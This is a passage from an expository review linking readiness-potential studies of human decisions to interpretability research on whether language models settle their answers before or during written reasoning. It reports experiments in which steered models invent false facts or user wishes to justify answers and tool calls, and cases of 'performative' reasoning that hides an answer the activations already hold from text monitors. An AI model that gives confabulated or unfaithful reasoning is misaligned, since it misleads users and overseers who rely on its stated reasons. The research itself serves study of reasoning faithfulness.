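To explain the difference, Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to include two pairs of accumulators. One pair, in an unspecified "Region X", responds to how much the person values each charity. The other, in the supplementary motor area (SMA), mainly accumulates noise. Each pair has one accumulator for the higher-rated charity and one for the lower-rated charity, and the first to reach the threshold wins.

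In deliberate trials, only the pair in Region X can trigger a press. The SMA pair keeps running but has no threshold, so its level at the time of the press is a matter of chance. Aligning the simulated trials to the press therefore doesn't select for high fluctuations in the SMA, and the average shows only a slight slope. In arbitrary trials, the SMA pair triggers the press, so aligning the trials does select for high fluctuations, which produces the familiar RP.

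The fitted numbers show how the role of noise differs. Without noise, an accumulator with drift I, leak k and threshold β would reach the threshold after

t = −(1/k) ln(1 − kβ/I).

For the preferred charity in easy deliberate trials, I = 0.23, k = 0.52 and β = 0.3. The formula gives 2.18 seconds, close to the 2.13 seconds people took. For the corresponding accumulator in easy arbitrary trials, I = 0.24 and k = 0.53, which gives 2.05 seconds, but people pressed after only 0.98 seconds. The model accounts for the earlier presses with noise almost three times as strong, which often pushes one of the accumulators across the threshold early. The two drifts are also nearly equal in arbitrary trials (0.24 and 0.21), so noise largely determines which accumulator reaches the threshold first. In easy deliberate trials the drifts are 0.23 and 0.06, and the preferred charity's accumulator almost always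 gets there first.

The researchers fitted the model to people's response times and choices before comparing its predictions with the EEG. But they had assumed that the SMA's threshold plays no part in deliberate trials, which almost guarantees that the model will produce no RP in them. They acknowledge that any model would give a similar result if it made deliberate decisions independent of that threshold. The simulation therefore shows that the accumulator account is compatible with the finding, but not that it is the right explanation.

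### What the experiment leaves open

Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants when they became aware of their decision, because they considered W reports unreliable and knew that watching a clock can change the RP. So the experiment cannot show whether awareness came before or after the brain had settled on a charity. They also say it provides no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones.

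Even without an RP, other brain activity may have predicted the choice. The RP is one signal, measured here at one electrode on top of the head. Maoz and colleagues expect other brain activity to precede deliberate choices, perhaps in regions that represent value. They think denying this would amount to dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the brain. If something like Region X exists, its activity might begin well before the person knows which charity they will choose.

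Participants had also rated every charity beforehand, so they may have been applying old preferences instead of making new decisions. Maoz and colleagues reply that nobody could have memorised the preferred charity in all 1,225 possible pairs, and that hard pairs took longer than easy ones. The names therefore probably didn't just trigger a learned response, but people may still have done much of their deliberating during the rating session, when nobody was recording their brains.

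### Other experiments disagree

Verbaarschot and colleagues found no difference in RPs between people playing a computer game with a goal and people pressing buttons spontaneously in a similar-looking game without one. In the first game, Free Wally, players try to free a captive whale. Five people appear on each side of a hill and gradually turn out to be friends or hunters. Once per round, the player can wash away everyone on one side, and has to decide whether to do it, when, and on which side. With only about 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but they should have been able to see if one group had no RP at all.

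In *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task* (Blignaut and van den Heever, 2022), participants decided which of two accused criminals to convict or acquit. They believed that some of their answers would help researchers select jurors for a mock trial and that the rest did not count. An RP began about 300 milliseconds before the key press for both kinds of answer. But the researchers had filtered out slow changes in the EEG, so the result provides little evidence about the earlier part of the RP, on which Libet's argument depends.

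In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025), again including Maoz, had 50 people choose between two packages of virtual paint by squeezing a handgrip. The paint earned them money in some blocks and was worthless in others. The researchers expected the RP before rewarded choices to be the same size as before unrewarded ones, or smaller, but it was larger. Making the rewarded choices harder, by having people compare two features instead of one, did not noticeably change the RP.

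Pech and colleagues conclude that a meaningful goal matters more than how complex the deliberation is. But their participants also squeezed harder when money was at stake, and earlier work had linked greater effort with a larger RP. The increase in RP may therefore be due more to effort than to acting for a reason.

The experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. For example, players in Free Wally could choose when to act, whereas people doing the charity task were asked to respond as soon as they had decided. In the experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues, people could skip a long wait to earn money, and an RP preceded their skips. They had a reason to skip but little reason to do so at any particular second, so chance could still have affected the timing. Even within one action, what a person chooses and when they move may depend on different processes.

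Together, these studies don't support the general claim that the RP disappears when people act for reasons. But they also give no grounds for assuming that the RP before a reasoned choice marks an unconscious decision about what to choose.

### Had Libet's volunteers already decided?

Another objection is that the volunteers had already consciously decided to move when they agreed to the task. According to *The performance of mind*, this decision guides the gradual build-up of brain activity that leads to the movement.

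Bonicalzi and Haggard describe a theory that adds a third level, motor intention, below distal and proximal intentions. A motor intention specifies the details of the movement, and the person may not be aware of it. In Libet's experiment, the RP comes before the reported proximal intention to flex the wrist now, but after the distal intention to flex it at some point during each trial.

Suppose you decide at breakfast to phone a friend that evening. If brain activity begins half a second before you feel the urge to pick up the phone, this doesn't show that you decided to call unconsciously. It's also hard to argue that you only inferred your intention after acting, as Wegner proposed for the feeling of will, because you already had the intention at breakfast.

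The objection refutes the claim that Libet timed the whole decision to act, but it doesn't show that the distal intention began consciously. Nobody recorded the volunteers' brains while they were deciding whether to take part, and unconscious activity may have preceded that decision too. Bonicalzi and Haggard accept that such criticisms don't refute the basic claim that intentional actions have unconscious antecedents. They suggest that intentions may matter at stages of an action other than its initiation.

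Calling the earlier activity an antecedent doesn't specify its role. It might settle the choice, or it might only bring the options to mind so that the person can weigh them. Libet's data can't distinguish these possibilities, because the data concern a choice the volunteers had already made.

### Timing a reasoned choice

Some evidence suggests that brain activity predicts deliberate choices. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* reports recordings from 193 cells in people choosing between money now and money later. Activity predicted the choice before people made it in 48 of 50 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. The same was true of 51 of 68 cells in the amygdala and 51 of 75 in the hippocampus, both deep in the temporal lobe. The activity of many of these cells also differed between easy and hard decisions.

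Such predictions are unsurprising, since a person weighing two offers must represent them somehow. A cell that responds to how good the later offer is will help predict whether the person takes it, even if the cell has no part in the decision. And a prediction made before the choice isn't necessarily made before awareness, because the person may already be consciously leaning one way.

The typing experiment in *Action fluency and conscious intention* comes closer to comparing preparation with awareness, because people were pursuing a goal and reported their intentions before acting. When a tone interrupted an intention to type a word, EEG activity had already shifted towards the side of the brain opposite the hand that would type its first letter. But the tones came at random moments, and the intention may have begun some time before the tone, so the result doesn't show whether the preparation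 or the intention came first.

A direct test would need a task in which people have reasons to choose, care about the outcome and can decide not to act. It would also have to measure when they become aware of *what* they will choose, not just that they are about to move. Verbaarschot and colleagues suggest adapting the random-beep method for this, so that people cancel their action if they already know, when a beep sounds, which action they will take.

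Researchers would also have to show that brain activity predicts more than they could work out from the options and the person's values. In the charity experiment, the earlier ratings alone predicted 99 per cent of easy deliberate choices and 83 per cent of hard ones. This means only that people's preferences were fairly stable, not that they had unconsciously made those choices in advance. Hard choices leave more room for brain activity to improve the predictions, and a similar contrast between easy and hard questions matters for language models.

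Researchers could test whether a predicted choice is already fixed by giving people a new reason to choose differently as soon as their brain activity predicts what they will choose. If people often switched, the early activity would be a bias or an intention they could still revise, and their later deliberation would still make a difference.

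## Can a model's answer be read before it starts to reason in writing?

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased cue in the prompt can change a language model's answer even though its written reasoning never mentions the cue. The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at different points. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions. Both teams studied only what the models wrote, and other researchers have since looked for the answer in the models' activations.

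### The last token before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. The models had to judge whether sentences about sport are plausible, spot anachronisms (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), say whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a conclusion follows from a few premises.

If x is the list of activations at the prompt's final colon, and μ(yes) and μ(no) are its averages over the training questions that ended in yes and in no, the probe's direction is

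w = μ(yes) − μ(no),

and the score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activations and this direction:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖).

Suppose x had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (3, 1) for yes and (1, 3) for no. Then w = (2, −2). A new question with activations (4, 2) scores 4/(√20 × √8) = 0.32, and one with (2, 3) scores −2/(√13 × √8) = −0.20, so the first question is more likely to get a yes.

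The researchers computed the AUC at every layer and reported the highest one for each model and task. Choosing the layer by its test result slightly inflates the reported AUC. The last column of the table shows the average change in accuracy across the five models when they reasoned in writing.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Effect of reasoning on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
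| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Sports sentences | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 pairs of model and task. On anachronisms, the probe was predicting the model's own answer rather than the correct one. The smallest Qwen model got 67 per cent of these questions right when it reasoned, yet the probe's AUC for that model was 0.99. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.67, assuming the model's mistakes were equally common in both directions.

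Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, which had the lowest AUCs. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they reason, so there is less to read beforehand. That is plausible, but the individual models don't fit the pattern well. On logical deduction, the larger Gemma model gained 24 points from reasoning, far more than any other model, and had the highest AUC, while the smaller Gemma model gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports sentences, yet their answers were much easier to predict.

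Chance may explain some of the low values. The software picked tokens with some randomness, and the smaller Gemma model got only 62 per cent of the logic questions right, compared with about half for guessing. If a model's answer would often differ between runs, no probe can predict it reliably, whether or not the model's reasoning is useful.

### Taking the reasoning away

To see how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model complete the final answer. In 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task, this changed at most 20 per cent of the answers. Both exceptions were on sports sentences, where the larger Gemma model changed 52 per cent of its answers and the smallest Qwen model changed 32 per cent.

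In the other test, the language model GPT-5 slightly edited each model's own reasoning so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. This had a much larger effect on some tasks. It changed 52 to 78 per cent of the answers on anachronisms, 18 to 40 per cent on logical deduction, 16 to 54 per cent on sports sentences and 10 to 38 per cent on social acceptability. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so the margin of error is up to about 14 points either way.

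The anachronism results are the most informative. The probe could predict these answers almost perfectly before the reasoning, and removing the reasoning rarely changed them, but bad reasoning overturned more than half. The probe therefore detected something more like an intention the model could still abandon than a strict commitment. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly". On social acceptability, where the AUC was just as high, the models mostly kept their answers despite bad reasoning. A high AUC therefore shows that an answer is predictable when nobody interferes with the reasoning, but not that it would survive such interference.

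### Whether to call a tool

The five models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final results. Cox and colleagues also tried their probe on one of these models, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than in the other models on the remaining tasks. The researchers suggest that in reasoning models, more of the computation that determines the answer happens during the written reasoning.

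Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found strong early signals in reasoning models for a different kind of choice, whether to call a tool. Tools are outside programs that, for example, look up the weather. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request with a list of available tools, and tried to predict whether the model would call one. The right response might instead be to answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that no tool fits.

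Their probes used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. They trained separate probes at several layers and at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

Before the first reasoning token, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, it dropped, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The early drop might mean that the models became less settled as they began to consider the request. But each position had its own probe, so the same information may just have been harder to extract there.

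The predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. If a model calls a tool on about half of the requests, two unrelated sets of predictions would match about half of the time. Most choices were therefore predictable from the start, although the prediction changed during the reasoning in a minority of cases.

Some of the prompts listed no tools, so one can predict from the prompt alone that the model won't call one. A choice that can be read from the activations need not be one that the model has already made. It is harder to predict *which* tool a model will call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that this can also be read at the last token of the prompt. The method is to average the activations for a few example requests per tool and see which average a new request's activations most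 resemble.

### Changing the answer by steering

A probe can find information that the model never uses. According to *ChainSearch* (2026), for example, probes could predict early in a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction did not consistently improve the answers. Pushing of this kind is known as steering. While the model runs, researchers replace its activations x at some layer with

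x′ = x + αw,

where w is the direction found by the probe and α sets how hard to push. With the direction used by Cox and colleagues, a positive α pushes towards yes and a negative α towards no. If the answer changes, the direction affects the output and isn't merely correlated with it.

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a new random direction at right angles to w for each question. They did this because any strong push can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions will flip half of its answers.

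Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random directions in every case, though the random directions flipped up to about half. The gap was widest in the largest model of each family, mainly because random steering affected those models less. Cox and colleagues report a flip rate of over 50 per cent in the abstract of the conference version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. Guessing alone could produce almost that figure, so the comparison with random directions is better evidence than the rate. The flip rates exclude the many outputs that strong steering made too garbled to contain a readable answer.

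Esakkiraja and colleagues constructed their direction in the same way, by subtracting the average activations for requests without a tool call from the average for requests with one. For each combination of model and question set, they tried to prevent 100 calls that the model would otherwise have made and to induce 100 that it would not. With the strongest steering, they obtained these flip rates:

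| Model and question set | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers used a direction from an unrelated task, in which a model judges statements true or false. This direction was about as large as the tool direction but flipped no choices. The result is cleaner than the one from random directions and makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the flips. But many choices did not change even under the strongest steering, especially those of GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call.

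In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steering from one tool towards another switched the call for 56 to 78 per cent of new pairs of tools, across eight models. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well. They speculate that this model relies more on its written reasoning. The steering method may instead have been unsuited to the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique.

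### Reasons for an imposed answer

When steering changes an answer, the model still writes out reasons before giving it. Cox and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether these reasons contained anything false and whether the answer followed from them. They call it confabulation when the answer follows from false reasons, and non-entailment when the reasons are true but the answer doesn't follow.

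The sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible because Messi plays football and free throws belong to basketball. To justify calling it plausible, a steered model has to invent something, such as that Messi is a basketball player. In one recorded case, researchers steered a model towards approving of "telling on people", and it wrote that this is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable. In another, the prompt stated that the golfer Mel finished above Ada, but the model reversed the order and concluded that Ada could have come first.

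In other cases, called non-entailment, the model's final answer doesn't follow from its written reasoning. One model that had to rank fruit by price correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

The most common result, however, was a mixture of false premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, rather than confabulation alone. Cox and colleagues had the judge classify a random sample of 200 steered responses twice to check its consistency, and the two rounds agreed on about 82 per cent of them. In the first round, the judge labelled 108 responses as mixed, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It counted the other five as sound, presumably by mistake. Mixed responses became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that part of the effect of steering is confusion.

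Esakkiraja and colleagues give an example of a strained justification. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, it noted the same problem but reasoned that the volume tool might be the way to play the song, and set the volume to 100. The researchers classify this as overriding a constraint because the model mentioned the obstacle before dismissing it.

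Invention was more common. Two language models judged the cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on the When2Call questions, and they agreed on 58 of them. In 53 of those 58, Qwen3-4B had made up a fact, a setting or a wish of the user's to justify the call. It had originally made no call on these requests, often because information was missing or no tool fitted, so calling a tool would usually require it to make something up.

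Steering away from a call more often produced hesitation. A single doubt is enough to justify not acting, and almost any request leaves room for one. When asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched immediately. When steered away from the call, it wrote almost three times as much, said it might also need the name of the state, and ended by asking the user for more details.

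Models also invent support when they choose among several options. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes a direction, found at the end of each option's text, that marks how correct a model judges that option to be. Steering along it made models from three families invent reasons for the option that the researchers had picked. The effect was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which fits the low AUCs that Cox and colleagues found for logical deduction.

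### Steering continued during the reasoning

Neither of the two main steering experiments isolates the effect of the state before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues added their direction at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. They never altered the activations at the colon, where the probe had read the early answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer while the model read the prompt, but they kept steering while it reasoned and answered. The flips show that these directions can affect the outcome at some point, but not that the state before the reasoning fixes it by itself.

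Cox and colleagues accept that some of the effect may come from pushing directly on the final "yes" or "no". This weakens their argument from non-entailment, which is that if the reasoning stays correct while the answer changes, the direction must influence the answer by some route other than the written text. That is right, but the route could be a push on the last word, with no early answer involved.

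The false premises also have another explanation. Cox and colleagues think the probe detects general concepts such as "implausible", not a specific plan to answer no. Adding a concept like plausibility while the model is writing about Messi might make "basketball player" a likelier continuation. The model would then be reasoning properly from a fact the steering had corrupted, instead of justifying an answer it already had. However, Cox and colleagues point out that the false premises were well chosen to lead to the imposed answer, at least in the coherent cases.

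The reasoning also seems to contribute to the flips. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without written reasoning, and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it in both modes. At the strongest setting, 18 to 29 per cent of its choices flipped when it answered directly, compared with 26 to 62 per cent when it reasoned first. If the state before the reasoning alone settled the choice, steering should have worked at least as well without the reasoning. Steering was probably more effective with reasoning because the hundreds of extra tokens gave it more opportunities to act.

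The activations before the reasoning also seem to contain little of the argument that follows. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes that they "generally encode limited foresight" about later reasoning, and that predictions of upcoming tokens quickly get worse with distance. A model may therefore have a likely answer at the start but still have to produce the steps one by one, and steering can influence every step.

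In a better experiment, researchers would steer the model only up to the last token of the prompt, then let it reason undisturbed. If the answer still flipped, the early state would have caused the change, though perhaps by altering the reasoning. As a complementary test, Cox and colleagues propose steering during the reasoning but stopping just before the final answer.

### Forecasts with and without reasoning

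Researchers can also find out what a model would answer at the start by making it answer immediately. This method, called forced answering, requires no probes or steering. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used it on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompt usually includes news articles. To force an answer, the researchers inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, followed by the marker that opens the answer. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

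The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of 302 test questions. The figures were 64 and 56 per cent on two other question sets. The questions were open-ended, so two answers would rarely match by chance, whereas yes-or-no answers often would. The model also stated nearly the same confidence with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4 per cent of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time.

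Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. But two methods can give the same answer without one determining the other. Someone may guess that a bill comes to 60 pounds, then add it up and get 60 without relying on the guess. Forecasting questions may be especially prone to such agreement. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model was right at least 86 per cent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they didn't. A model can find an answer that is in the prompt with or without reasoning, but reasoning can't supply news that the prompt leaves out.

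Reasoning may also have changed fewer than the remaining third of answers, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even with little randomness, the smaller model gave its most common answer to a question in only 66 per cent of runs on average.

The forced answers also showed when the model had no clear favourite. Sarfati and colleagues listed the eight likeliest answers to each question, scaled their probabilities p to add up to 1, and measured how spread out they were by the entropy

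H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy H is 0 if all the probability is on one answer, 0.33 if it is split 90 to 10 between two answers, and 0.69 if it is split evenly between them. After normal reasoning, the model was right on about 56 per cent of the questions in the third with the lowest entropy, 39 per cent in the middle third and 13 per cent in the highest. The researchers skipped the reasoning when measures of this kind indicated a clear favourite, which cut the generated text by 30 to 47 per cent with no measurable loss of accuracy. The reasoning was mostly unnecessary for those questions, though this doesn't show what role it played when the model did produce it.

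They also trained probes on the smaller model to predict, before it began to reason, whether its forecast would turn out to be correct. These probes reached an AUC of about 0.76. They did not predict the forecast itself, so this result is not comparable with the AUCs for yes-or-no answers or tool calls. A model's activations may reflect how hard a question is before the model has any particular answer.

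They also examined the problem that Turpin and colleagues raised. They removed news articles from the smaller model's prompts one at a time and found 460 cases in which this clearly shifted the probability the model stated in its forecast. In 107 of them (23 per cent), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. But when they added a misleading article, the model usually followed it and said so. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5 per cent of questions.

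### Early leanings that reasoning overturns

Some early answers change during reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times. Nine of those ten came after it had reasoned at length.

Jo then used an "activation oracle", a second language model trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. It answered "walk" even in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". This suggests that the model favoured walking by default and that reasoning occasionally changed the outcome late on.

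The evidence is thin. It concerns one question and one model, and in most runs Jo took these readings after the model had written some text. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. As a check, Jo tested it at a point where the model had begun to write "walk". The oracle got only 2 of 16 cases right when asked what answer the model would give, but 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

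In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a task in which reasoning changes most of the decisions. They gave the same model, Qwen3-8B, part of a group conversation and had it choose whether to speak or stay silent. When it answered directly, it chose to speak at 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned first, this fell to 23 per cent, but the model missed 58 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3 per cent.

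Probes correspondingly showed that the model's decision became readable only during its reasoning. In a version that Mendi and Bent had trained to answer directly, the decision was already readable at the prompt. Mendi and Bent caution that switching reasoning on may itself change the model's general behavior, whatever the reasoning contains. Even so, Qwen3-8B's immediate answer is a poor guide to its answer after reasoning on this task, whereas for most of the forecasting questions the two answers were the same.

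## When does the answer become fixed during written reasoning?

A model that starts with a likely answer may drop it, return to it or replace it before finishing its reasoning. To find when the answer stops changing, researchers have to track it sentence by sentence. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Some conclude that models settle on an answer early and then keep writing, while others conclude that the answer stays open almost until the end.

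### Following an answer through the text

Researchers can use forced answering at any point in the reasoning, as well as before it. They let the model reason to the end and save the text. They then cut the text after the first sentence and force an answer, and repeat this after each later sentence. For a question with options A to D, this gives a sequence such as C, C, B, B, B, showing what the model would have answered at each point. However, the method interrupts the model in the middle of an argument and forces an answer it might not have given yet.

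A probe can follow the answer without interrupting. The difficulty is that the relevant information may sit at a few scattered tokens, so a probe that reads only the latest token often misses it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, therefore used attention probes, which pool the activations of all the tokens so far. The probe learns to give each token j a relevance score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

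w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i)).

If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, the last one gets about 91 per cent of the weight. The probe then uses the weighted average of the activations to predict A, B, C or D. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final answer correctly 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A probe that read one token at a time was correct 32 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

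In another approach, a second language model, the monitor, reads only the reasoning written so far and predicts which answer the first model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and told it not to solve the question itself, and to make no prediction if the text showed no clear preference. If the probe finds the answer long before the monitor does, the first model's activations contain an answer that its text does not yet show. The instruction to wait for a clear preference may have delayed the monitor's predictions, which would widen the gap between the two.

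### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to solve.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering both predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To measure this contrast, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose from 80 to 95 per cent over the whole reasoning and the monitor's from 30 to 95 per cent, the rises would be 0.15 and 0.65, and the difference would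 be 0.5. The researchers calculated this difference for each of 20 equal stretches of the reasoning and averaged the results.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

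DeepSeek-R1 shows a very clear contrast between easy and hard questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions is still more than half the gap on easy ones, so difficulty alone does not eliminate it. The measure also compares how quickly the probe and the monitor improve, rather than how well each performs, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that its activations already contain. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent from the start, and this hardly changed. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, by contrast, the probe at first predicted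 an answer that was right for Python 2. Late in the reasoning, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

If easy questions produce early answers, the same question should produce an earlier answer in a model for which it is easier. The researchers checked this with four smaller models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On the recall questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance in the smallest model and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. It started higher in larger models and highest in R1. But the best probes did about equally well in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the trend depends mostly on the smallest model and R1. R1 also differs from the smaller models in design and training as well as size.

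The team then looked at turning points in the text, where a model corrects itself, reports a sudden insight or reconsiders. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout. These responses contained about 2 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio. So a model that writes "wait" is more likely to be uncertain. The paper's abstract states that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That is stronger than the figures suggest, because the consistently confident responses still had turning points at about half the rate of the others.

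A particular "wait" is much harder to link to a particular change of answer. On recall questions, but not on science questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The results for both models also changed considerably when the researchers used a different window or a different threshold for a large shift.

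### Finding the commitment boundary

The gradual rise on hard questions is an average over many questions, so it could hide abrupt jumps, as the slope in an averaged EEG could. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examined individual runs and found a jump in most of them.

They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the GPQA-Diamond questions. They forced an answer after every sentence i and recorded the model's confidence p(i). The rise in confidence at that sentence is

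Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1),

and the sentence with the largest rise is the commitment boundary. If the confidence goes 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, starting from before the first sentence, the largest rise is 0.70 and the boundary is the third sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A boundary in the sense used here also requires that the answer stops changing afterwards. The largest rise doesn't guarantee this, but after it, the confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every run.

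On average, the boundary fell near the middle of the reasoning, but it varied widely between models. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens, depending on the task, whereas gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 per cent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty.

Before the boundary, the models often held a different answer with some confidence and then switched from it. On the MATH-500 problems, runs of gpt-oss-20b that included such a temporary answer were more than twice as long as runs that went straight to the final one. Most of the temporary answers reappeared when the model attempted the same problem again, so they were not random slips. In a typical pair of runs, 71 per cent of the temporary answers that occurred in either run occurred in both.

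### Corrupting the text before and after

To test whether the text on each side of the boundary matters, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), adding or subtracting up to five, and then forced the model to answer. In one version, they cut the text off at the boundary and altered numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the boundary.

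| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their own results don't support so strong a claim, because altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers. Some of these changes may be trivial, since the later text often repeats the answer and a model may simply copy an altered number. But if the model had been committed to its answer in the strict sense, the answer would not have changed even then.

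The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the intact calculation when the later text was corrupted, but had no intact copy when the earlier text was corrupted. The test therefore shows that the text up to the boundary usually contains enough to produce the answer. It doesn't rule out that the later text could have changed that answer, for example by exposing a mistake.

The researchers also left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and runs in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters removed the questions whose answers are most likely to be fixed from the start, so the average boundary over all questions would probably be earlier. They also removed most of the runs in which reasoning failed. Another filter discarded runs in which different answers began with the same token, because this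 made the confidence unreliable. On the AIME problems, this happened in 57 per cent of Gemma's runs.

Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so in a single run these words are a poor guide to whether the answer is still open. Boppana and colleagues did, however, find fewer turning points in responses that were confident throughout. Scalena and colleagues add that text after the boundary may have uses that forced answering can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a follow-up question.

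### Counting changes of answer

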